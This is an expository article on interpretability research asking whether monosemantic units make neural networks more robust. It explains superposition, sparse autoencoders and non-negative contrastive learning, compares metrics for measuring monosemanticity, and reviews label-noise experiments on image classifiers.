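# Do monosemantic representations make neural networks more robust?

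## What is a monosemantic representation, and why might it be more robust?

In a monosemantic representation, each unit of an artificial neural network responds to only one concept. The idea comes from interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Its original appeal was that a person can name a unit that has one meaning. More recently, some researchers have claimed that such units also make a network more robust to wrong labels, unfamiliar inputs and further training. Others argue that networks perform better when their units are less cleanly separated.

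### Units and concepts

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, which is the layer's representation of the input. Each entry in the list is a unit, and its value for a particular input is its activation. A layer of 512 units thus represents each image or word as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

A concept is a property of the input, such as "fur" or "written in French". Most researchers call this a "feature", but some use that word for the unit or its activation, which makes their papers easy to misread. Nobody has settled what should count as one concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, accept any property that most people would recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worry that this excludes properties people haven't discovered yet, such as a chemical structure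 that predicts how proteins fold. They lean towards counting any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network, and admit that this is slightly circular.

One example of a monosemantic unit is a neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia, a family of language models. It is active on French text and nearly inactive elsewhere. The researchers call it "apparently" monosemantic because it also fires on a French name in the middle of an English sentence, and because ruling out a very rare second meaning would require searching billions of words.

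A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, rather than a feature that cats and cars share, such as roundness or shininess. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active cannot tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car. Connections between polysemantic units are even more ambiguous. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links.

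### Superposition

The most common explanation for such units is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are units by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose a layer has two units and there are three concepts to store, red, green and blue. With one concept per unit, the first unit could go to red and the second to blue, and the layer would have no way of representing green. The alternative is to point the three colours in three directions, evenly spaced around a circle:

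$$\text{red}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\qquad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

All three colors now fit, and both units have become polysemantic. The first unit's activation rises with red and falls with green or blue, and the second's rises with green and falls with blue.

However, different mixtures can land on the same point. The three arrows add up to zero, so adding the same amount of every colour doesn't move the point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), and white lands on the same point as black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues remove the ambiguity by allowing at most two of the three colours at a time. Two mixtures that share a point always differ by an equal amount of all three colours, so the stronger one must contain all three and is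 excluded. As a result, white and salmon can no longer be represented.

A later layer reads a colour back by taking the inner product of the point with that colour's arrow. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 each for green and blue. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these two unwanted values, called interference, and leaves exactly red. When red and green are both at full strength, the readings after the ReLU are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and 0 for blue, which is the right pair of colours at half the right strength.

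Is the extra colour worth the interference? Elhage and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. For a purely linear network, in which concept $i$ has direction $W_i$ and importance $I_i$, the loss is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\left(W_j\cdot W_i\right)^2$$

The first sum measures the loss from concepts that the network leaves out, and the second measures the loss from overlap. If the three colours matter equally, with importance 1 each, dropping one of them gives a loss of 1. Storing all three as above gives a loss of 1.5, because there are six ordered pairs and each contributes (−1/2)², so a linear network has a lower loss if it drops a colour. If we add the ReLU and show the network one colour at a time, the overlap term vanishes because every overlap in this arrangement is negative, and storing all three gives a loss of 0.

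Overlap therefore causes harm when concepts occur together, which is rare if they are sparse. A concept is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as French is from most web pages. Two unrelated concepts that each appear in one input in a hundred appear together in only one in ten thousand. A network with many rare concepts to store gains more from keeping them all than it loses when some coincide. A wider network can also store more concepts with little overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

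*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a toy model in which the best arrangement tends to give each of the most important concepts its own dimension, make less important ones share dimensions, and leave out the least important. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) points out that mixed units can appear even when a network has units to spare, probably because there are many more ways to encode a computation with overlapping units than with separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping encoding.

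### Two routes to monosemantic units

One way to get monosemantic units is to train the network for them, and the most relevant method for the robustness debate is non-negative contrastive learning (NCL). In ordinary contrastive learning, a network receives two altered copies of the same image and learns, without labels, to give them similar representations and to give different images dissimilar ones. NCL also requires every output to be zero or positive. The inner product of two non-negative representations is zero only if no unit is active in both, so the network can fully separate two images only by using different units for them. The outputs become sparse, and each unit becomes active almost only on images of one class.

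However, sparse activation does not guarantee monosemantic units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this approach for language models and abandoned it. They had expected a monosemantic model to perform worse, but they had not expected units to stay polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. A small example illustrates their explanation, which does not depend on superposition. Suppose there are four equally likely concepts, A to D, each followed by its own next word, and the model has a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. A polysemantic unit that fires for both A and B gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69, because the model always guesses between two words.

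The other route leaves the trained network alone and rewrites its activations afterwards. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation vector $x$ and reconstructs it from a longer list of units, called latents, few of which are active at once. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

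$$c=\operatorname{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=M^{\top}c,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

Here $c$ contains the latents, and each row of the matrix $M$ is a direction that ideally represents one concept. The decoder reconstructs $x$ as a sum of these directions, weighted by the latents. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes latent activity, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. The rows of $M$ have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the rows longer.

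In the colour example, if the rows of $M$ are the three arrows and $b$ is zero, the SAE turns the two-unit code for pure red into (1, 0, 0), with one latent per colour. In a real language model, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the probability that the model predicts an "s" next. Many later SAEs keep only the K largest latents instead of using the penalty.

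NCL changes what the network learns, whereas an SAE computes its latents from the network's existing activations. The latents therefore cannot contain any information about the input that the activations lack. If a classifier is more robust when it uses the latents instead of the activations, the reason must be how the latents organize that information.

### What "robust" covers

Much of the evidence comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's representation while the network's own weights stay fixed. Training fits only one weight per unit and class, plus an offset. A probe's accuracy shows how accessible the information in the units is to a simple classifier.

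The simplest stress test corrupts the probe's training labels. Under symmetric label noise with rate $\eta$, each label has probability $\eta$ of changing to one of the other classes, picked at random. Learning can still be possible at high rates. With 100 classes and $\eta = 0.9$, a tenth of the labels stay correct and each wrong class receives only about 0.9% of them, so the right answer is still eleven times as common as any wrong one.

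Other tests change the inputs instead of the labels. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on, such as added blur or static, or sketches in place of photographs. An adversarial attack is a harsher test, in which someone chooses a small change to the input to cause an error.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on new data, usually a much smaller set. Unlike training a probe, it changes the network's weights. The network may memorise the few new examples, or lose abilities and safeguards.

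### Two opposed hypotheses

Researchers commonly expect interpretable units to make a network less accurate. In the colour example, a layer that gives each concept its own unit runs out of units and loses the concept left over, green. SAEs face a similar trade-off. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows in a simplified model that forcing latents to be monosemantic means using more of them at once or reconstructing the activations less well. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a widely accepted belief and disputes it, reporting that monosemantic representations perform better under noise.

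They hypothesize that separate units keep noise in one concept from disturbing the others. In the three-colour code, a small amount of green noise lowers the inner product with red by half that amount. If red had its own unit, the noise would not affect its inner product. Wrong labels could cause similar interference. Suppose a probe learns from InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, and someone has mislabelled a photograph of a car as "toaster". Fitting that label raises the weight from the neuron to "toaster", so every cat face then counts slightly as evidence for a toaster. If cats and cars had separate units, the wrong label would affect only how the probe classifies cars.

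The opposing hypothesis is that shared units are harder to break and hold more information. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, consider unit failure under dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction $D$ of the units in each layer. If only one unit carries a concept, the network loses the concept when that unit fails. A code that spreads each concept over several units can recover it. They estimate that after $N$ layers of dropout, a code without this redundancy keeps $(1-D)^N$ of its capacity, while one that corrects its errors keeps $1-D$. With five layers and a fifth of the units switched off in each, that is 33% compared with 80%.

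A monosemantic representation can include duplicate units as backups, but mixing features takes fewer units. Protecting "fur" and "wheels" against the loss of any one unit takes four units if each feature is duplicated. It takes only three if one unit represents "fur", another represents "wheels", and a third, polysemantic unit represents their sum.

The two halves of this second hypothesis are in tension, though. Marshall and Kirchner's redundant code gives up capacity in exchange for protection. A code that packs in as many concepts as possible has no redundancy, and on their account dropout damages it just as it damages the monosemantic one. A network that uses polysemantic units mostly for storage should therefore get little protection from them.

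The rival hypotheses also concern different kinds of damage, errors that spread between concepts and the loss of units, so they could both be right. In practice, researchers disagree about which effect dominates in trained networks, and so about whether to push units towards single meanings or away from them. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue for encouraging monosemanticity in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, against earlier work by Wang and colleagues that favoured inhibiting it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cited both sides in their November 2025 survey of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*, and wrote that the question "remains unsettled".

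## How is monosemanticity measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers who disagree about monosemanticity also measure it differently. Zhang and colleagues, who report that it makes networks more robust, look at which classes of image activate each unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, compare a unit's average responses to different classes, and report that accuracy can rise when units become less selective. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, argue for inhibiting monosemantic neurons and detect them by their unusually large activations. Yan and colleagues, who want to encourage monosemanticity, measure correlation. A finding made with one measure applies to the others only if the measures agree, and in some simple cases they don't.

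Measurement would be easy if we knew the true concepts. In toy models the researchers choose the concepts themselves, so *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) can switch on one concept at a time and see how each unit reacts. If $h_i(F_j)$ is the activation of unit $i$ when only concept $j$ is present, the score is

$$r_i=\frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\,h_i(F_j))}$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A unit that responds to one concept scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to two scores 0.5. The paper counts units above 0.999 as monosemantic. Nobody has a full list of concepts for a network trained on photographs or web text, so researchers have to use substitutes.

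### Classes as stand-ins for concepts

Image datasets usually come with class labels, which can take the place of concepts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, introduced a measure called semantic consistency along with NCL itself. It takes all the images that activate a unit and gives the share that belong to their most common class:

$$\text{consistency}_k=\max_c\frac{|A_k\cap X_c|}{|A_k|}$$

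Here $A_k$ is the set of images that activate unit $k$, and $X_c$ is the set of images in class $c$. On ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues report an average consistency of 1.0% for an ordinary contrastive network, 7.2% for an SAE trained on it and 12.3% for NCL. Even with NCL, on average about seven in eight of the images that activate a unit come from outside its main class.

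The ordinary network's 1.0% is exactly the share that each class has in a balanced set of 100 classes. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) similarly reports exactly 10.00% for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Ordinary contrastive outputs are almost never zero, so apparently every unit counts as active on every image. A unit that responded strongly to cats and barely to anything else would get the same 1.0%. Part of the gap between the ordinary network and NCL may therefore come from the zeros that NCL introduces, rather than from a change in what the units respond to.

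A unit can also score higher simply because it rarely fires. One that fires on a single image has a consistency of 100%. In an NCL network trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues found that how often a unit fires and how consistent it is had a rank correlation between −0.86 and −0.91. Some of this correlation is expected, because a unit for one class in a hundred should fire rarely. But a unit for something that many classes share, such as blue sky, gets a low score however cleanly it detects it. Cui and colleagues treat such units as an obstacle to training and let the network switch them off. On ImageNet-100 this raised consistency from 14.9% to 36.1%, while the accuracy of a linear probe barely changed (69.6% to 70.4%). A network can therefore more than double its score partly by suppressing units that may each have had a single meaning.

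Leavitt and Morcos use the class selectivity index, which takes the strength of the response into account:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. It is differentiable, which let Leavitt and Morcos train networks directly for or against selectivity. They acknowledge that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low score.

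### Rare and sparse activations

Wang, Di and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no labels and is cheap enough to compute during training. They reasoned that a monosemantic neuron fires rarely, because its concept is rare, and that its value then lies far from its usual level. Their example is a French neuron like the one that Gurnee and colleagues found. For a new activation $z$ of a unit with past mean $\bar z$ and variance $S^2$, their Monosemantic Scale is

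$$\phi(z)=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

This is the square of the standard score. Its average over the data used to compute the mean and variance is about 1 for every unit, so it can single out particular activations, but its average can't rank units. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each time it fires, it scores $(1-p)/p$, which is 99 if it fires on 1% of inputs. The score doesn't depend on what those inputs have in common, so a neuron that fires half the time on French and half on recipes scores as high as one that fires only on French, if both fire equally often.

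We can compare the measures using a hypothetical dataset with 100 equally common classes, 30 of which are furry animals. One unit outputs 1 for every furry animal and 0 otherwise. Another, a simplified version of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, outputs 1 for one class of cats and one class of cars, and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | "Fur" unit | Cat-and-car unit |
|---|---|---|
| Toy-model ratio, with the true concepts known | 1 | 0.5 |
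| Semantic consistency | 3.3% | 50% |
| Class selectivity index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Monosemantic Scale when the unit fires | 2.3 | 49 |
| Share of images on which the unit is zero | 70% | 98% |

Only the toy-model ratio gives the monosemantic unit the higher score. The example was deliberately chosen to be hard for the class-based measures, since fur appears in several classes, and these measures work better when the concepts are the classes themselves. But in most of the image experiments on robustness, the task is to predict the class. Units with high consistency match the labels that a probe has to learn, and they might help for that reason, whether or not each has a single meaning.

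Gurnee and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no inputs at all: the length of a unit's input weights multiplied by its bias, the constant that the unit adds before its ReLU. The idea comes from a simple model of superposition. Suppose that $n$ concepts, only one of which can be present at a time, have directions evenly spaced around a circle. A unit should output 1 for its own concept and 0 for the two neighbouring ones. If its weights give $a$ for its own concept, they give $a\cos(2\pi/n)$ for a neighbour, so the bias $b$ has to satisfy $a+b=1$ and $a\cos(2\pi/n)+b=0$. Solving for $b$ gives the formula that Yan and colleagues quote for the product, if we take the weights to have length 1:

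$$b\,\lVert W\rVert=\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n)-1}$$

The result is 0 for four concepts, −1 for six and about −2.4 for eight. The more concepts share the space, the more negative the bias has to be to keep the unit inactive when a neighbouring concept appears. However, a unit with only one meaning may also need a strongly negative bias, for instance to stay inactive when its concept is only faintly present. The product can't be computed for the Llama language models, because they have no biases.

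Activation sparsity is an even simpler measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues count an entry of a representation as zero if it is smaller than 0.00001, and find that about 90% of entries are zero for a typical image under NCL and practically none under ordinary contrastive learning. Yan and colleagues instead use the variance across units as a sign of sparsity, because a few large values among many small ones give a large variance. But doubling every activation quadruples the variance without making the representation any sparser. A sparse representation can also be polysemantic, as Bricken and colleagues found when they allowed only one unit to be active at a time. Researchers often judge SAEs by their reconstruction error and the number of latents active at once, but Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous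 Words*, object that neither number measures whether a latent can distinguish two meanings of one word.

### Decorrelation

Since the weight-and-bias product doesn't work for Llama, Yan and colleagues instead measure decorrelation between inputs, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their activations. Two inputs are decorrelated if their lists of activations are perpendicular. This differs from decorrelation between units, which means that the units' values don't rise and fall together across many inputs. Yan and colleagues also build a related penalty into preference tuning, which trains a language model on people's choices between answers.

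Decorrelated units can be polysemantic. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent concepts with equal variance, and a network represents them with the units

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The covariance of $u$ and $v$ is half the difference between the variances of $a$ and $b$, which is zero. So the units are uncorrelated even though each responds to both concepts.

Monosemantic units can also be correlated, because concepts in the world are. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of images and leashes in 5%, and leashes appear only with dogs. One unit outputs 1 exactly when there is a dog, and another exactly when there is a leash. Their correlation is

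$$\frac{0.05-0.10\times0.05}{\sqrt{0.10\times0.90}\,\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}}\approx0.69$$

Penalizing this correlation would push the network to stop a clean unit from firing for some instances of its concept. For example, if the dog unit fired only for dogs without a leash, the correlation would fall to about −0.05. SAEs sometimes develop a similar fault called "feature absorption", in which a latent for a general concept doesn't fire in specific cases that another latent has taken over. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes this fault from other kinds of redundancy.

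Decorrelation between inputs has a more basic problem, because it doesn't depend on the choice of units at all. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* includes a short proof for any training objective that relies only on similarities between pairs of inputs. If $R$ is a rotation and $f(x)$ is the representation of input $x$, then

$$(Rf(x))^{\top}(Rf(x'))=f(x)^{\top}R^{\top}R\,f(x')=f(x)^{\top}f(x')$$

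Suppose one unit responds to fur and another to wheels, so that a dog is (1, 0) and a car is (0, 1). Rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both concepts, but the cosine similarity between the dog and the car is 0 before and after, so it can't distinguish the two representations. NCL rules out most rotations by requiring non-negative outputs.

Yan and colleagues nevertheless offer a derivation that links decorrelation to monosemanticity. They consider a linear layer $Z=WX$, in which each column of $X$ is an input. They assume that the directions of different concepts don't overlap, so that $W^{\top}W$ is a diagonal matrix $D$, and that the inputs are uncorrelated, so that $X^{\top}X=I$. From this they conclude that

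$$Z^{\top}Z=X^{\top}W^{\top}WX=D$$

which would mean that the activations for different inputs are uncorrelated too. The last step is wrong. Substituting $D$ for $W^{\top}W$ gives $X^{\top}DX$, which is diagonal only in special cases, such as when all the diagonal entries of $D$ are equal or when each input contains only one concept.

A small counterexample has two units that each read exactly one concept, one with weight 1 and the other with weight 2, so that $D=\operatorname{diag}(1,4)$. Let the two inputs be $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. They are perpendicular, as the derivation requires, and $X$ is a 45-degree rotation. Then

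$$X^{\top}DX=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries are 1.5 instead of 0, and the cosine similarity of the two activations is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. These units are about as monosemantic as units can be, but their decorrelation score is 0.4, while perpendicular activations would score the maximum of 1. Decorrelated units can also be polysemantic. If $W$ is a 45-degree rotation, then $W^{\top}W=I$ and $Z^{\top}Z=I$, so everything is decorrelated, but each unit mixes both concepts.

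When Yan and colleagues tuned models on preferences, decorrelation and the weight-and-bias product followed similar trends across layers, which they take as empirical validation. But they measured the product in versions of GPT-2 and decorrelation in Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't show that the two measures agree on any one network. Decorrelation may still help by keeping representations diverse, but that wouldn't be evidence that monosemantic units help.

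### Newer measures

Since 2025, several groups have designed measures specifically for monosemanticity, mostly for SAEs. The Feature Monosemanticity Score of Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, starts from texts with labels for a concept, such as toxicity. A decision tree, a classifier that splits the data on one unit at a time, finds the unit that best predicts the label. Call its accuracy $a_0$. They then remove that unit and train a new tree, whose best unit has accuracy $a_1$. They also record the accuracy $c_i$ as a tree uses more and more units. For one concept, the score is

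$$\text{FMS}=a_0\cdot\frac{\text{local}+\text{global}}{2},\qquad \text{local}=2(a_0-a_1),\qquad \text{global}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_0)$$

The local score is high if the concept becomes undetectable without its best unit, and the global score is high if extra units improve detection little. In an SAE for the language model Llama 3, the best latent for one concept had an accuracy of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79, for an overall score of 0.34. Accuracy barely fell when Härle and colleagues removed the best latent, so other latents must have carried much of the same information.

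This tests whether a concept is confined to one unit, but that unit may also respond to other concepts. A latent that detects toxicity perfectly and also fires on recipes can still get a perfect score if the test set contains no recipes. Backup units lower the score, even though they might make a network more robust. If two identical latents both detect toxicity perfectly, removing one changes nothing, so the local score is 0 and the overall score is 0.5, although both latents are monosemantic.

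Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs with the networks they came from. They first took the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each concept and counted how many were shared. With four parts of speech as the concepts, about 38% of these units were common to all four in the language model Gemma 2, and about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents. But they argue that overlap is too crude, because a unit can respond to several concepts at clearly different strengths. Their alternative measures how far apart the distributions of a unit's activations are for the $k$ concepts:

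$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac1k\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution of activations for concept $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For news articles on four subjects, the average score was 0.37 in the original network, 0.65 in the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.71 in one with 65,000. SAEs scored higher than the original network on all five datasets.

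That is good evidence that concepts are easier to tell apart in the SAEs' latents, but a unit can score highly without having a single meaning. A unit that always outputs 1 for nouns, 2 for verbs, 3 for adjectives and 4 for adverbs gets a perfect score of 1 while responding to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues call such a unit monosemantic, but it is polysemantic on the usual definition. They also give a score of 1 to any unit that activates for only one concept. This favours SAEs, because a latent that fires only once in the whole test automatically gets the top score.

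Other measures don't need concept labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit by the average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations. The similarity comes from a separate network, and the choice of network affects the scores. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the image-and-text model CLIP gives even random pairs of images an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for the image model DINOv3, so scores based on CLIP were higher across the board. The measure proposed in that paper doesn't use a separate network. It gives a latent a high score if the images that activate it also share many of their other active latents.

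Filus and Pokuciński then computed both scores for the same latents, one of the few direct tests of whether two measures agree. The rank correlation between the scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, depending on the model and the SAE. It was mostly high for DINOv3 and lowest for some of the sparsest SAEs on CLIP. When the researchers deleted the latent that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell further in SAEs with higher average scores on either measure, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. The SAEs also differed in how many latents they allowed to be active, so sparsity may explain part of the effect.

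Another approach is to have a language model describe what a latent responds to, and test whether the description predicts the latent's activity. Zhang and Wang point out that testing only whether the latent fires can be worthless. If a latent fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, a random sample of text will probably contain neither. A description that leaves out Los Angeles then looks perfect, because the right answer is always "does not fire". They instead ask a language model to rank three examples with low, medium and high activation. To check the method, they built 80 artificial latents and gave each a correct description and one that swapped high and medium activation. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents, while tests of whether the latent fires did so for at most 22.

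In the ordering test, run on more than 600 SAEs, the language model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would give 17%. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant effect. But an average over all latents gives a rarely used latent as much weight as one that is active all the time, so it can make an SAE look more monosemantic than the latents that contribute most to its activation.

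### One word for several properties

Filus and Pokuciński write that there is no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the problem starts with the definition. It identifies five criteria in current research, and the same unit can meet one but fail another. The criteria are that a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description in plain language, plays a single causal role in the model's computation, and can't be split into smaller parts.

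According to the paper, a unit is monosemantic only if it both corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation and can't be split further in a way that improves the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Because the second condition depends on the level of detail, a "fur" unit can be one concept to someone studying animals and several to someone studying coats.

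Semantic consistency, class selectivity, the Monosemantic Scale, sparsity and decorrelation all describe patterns of activation, and the weight-and-bias product describes a unit's parameters. None of these measures tests how a unit affects the rest of the network, so by the paper's standard they are indirect evidence at best. Zhang and colleagues can be right that monosemanticity helps, as they measured it, even if Leavitt and Morcos are also right that reducing selectivity helps.

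## Do monosemantic features help a classifier learn from wrong labels?

Zhang and colleagues report that monosemantic features helped linear probes most when the probes were trained on wrong labels. They compared an ordinary image representation with two that were more monosemantic, and both of these did better at every level of label noise tested, by more than 13 percentage points in the most extreme case. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on language models and found no average gain.

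### The image experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 without using the labels. The ordinary version used SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning. For NCL they kept SimCLR's settings and added a ReLU to the output, so that $f_+(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(f(x))$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCL}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\exp\left(f_+(x)^{\top}f_+(x^+)\right)}{\exp\left(f_+(x)^{\top}f_+(x^+)\right)+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\left(f_+(x)^{\top}f_+(x_i^-)\right)}$$

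Here $x$ and $x^+$ are the two altered copies of one image, and the $x_i^-$ are $M$ other images.

The third representation came from an SAE trained on the ordinary network's outputs. It has 2,048 latents and keeps the 256 largest for each image. Most SAEs have many more latents than inputs, but this one has the same number, so it has no extra units for concepts that share a unit in the original.

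The researchers then froze all three representations and trained a linear probe on each for 50 passes through the data, with symmetric label noise. They measured accuracy on images with correct labels:

| Dataset | Representation | 0% noise | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 54.6 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAE | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
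| CIFAR-100 | NCL | 52.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 66.8 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | SAE | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | NCL | 66.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 48.1 |

With clean labels, neither method helps, and NCL loses 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. The advantage appears once some labels are wrong. The reported margins of error are at most 0.4 points, so most of the differences are too large to be chance variation between runs. But the gains are only 0.6 to 3.7 points at 10% and 30% noise, and the large ones come at the highest noise rates. The first version of the paper also reports results at intermediate rates. On CIFAR-100, NCL's lead is 3.0 points at 80% noise and 9.2 at 90%.

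### How a probe can learn when 90% of labels are wrong

Under symmetric noise with $C$ classes and noise rate $\eta$, the probability that an image $x$ carries label $k$ after corruption is

$$\tilde P(k\mid x)=\frac{\eta}{C-1}+\left(1-\frac{\eta C}{C-1}\right)P(k\mid x)$$

where $P(k\mid x)$ is the probability that $k$ is the correct label. With 100 classes and 90% noise, this comes to 1/110 plus one eleventh of $P(k\mid x)$, which is where the correct label's eleven-to-one lead comes from. With 100 classes, the most likely class stays the most likely at any noise rate below 99%. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible classifier would choose the same classes as it would with clean labels.

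The training data are limited. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so at 90% noise about 50 keep the right label and each of the 99 wrong labels goes to four or five. A probe with 2,048 inputs and 100 classes has 204,800 weights to fit to 50,000 images, or about four per image, so it can easily memorise individual wrong labels. Overfitting therefore probably explains most of the ordinary probe's fall from 66.8% to 34.5% on ImageNet-100. The remaining question is why the other two representations overfit less.

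Ordinary contrastive features already resist wrong labels quite well. With 60% of labels wrong, the ordinary probe loses only 5 points on CIFAR-100 and 12 on ImageNet-100. Researchers had studied this resistance before anyone linked it to monosemantic units, and two of their explanations don't require a unit to have a single meaning. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (2022) traces the resistance to the singular values of the representation matrix, which describe how variation among images is divided between directions. Xu et al., in *Uniform Noise Distribution and Compact Clusters*, attribute it to self-supervised training, which gathers each class into a tight cluster, far from the others.

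### Fine-tuning on wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks on ImageNet-100 with wrong labels. They started from the ordinary contrastive network and used either the standard cross-entropy loss or a non-negative version of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\exp\left(f_+(x)^{\top}w_y\right)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp\left(f_+(x)^{\top}w_c\right)}$$

Here $y$ is the label and $w_c$ contains the classifier's weights for class $c$. The only change is the ReLU on the representation, which raised semantic consistency from 3.4% to 20.6% when 20% of labels were wrong.

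The two losses give nearly the same accuracy with clean labels (75.6% for the standard loss and 76.1% for the non-negative one). The gap is 4.3 points at 50% noise, 13.5 points at 80% (32.7% compared with 46.2%), and 13.0 points at 90% (15.3% compared with 28.3%). The paper's text gives the largest improvement as 11.9 points, which matches none of the plotted values.

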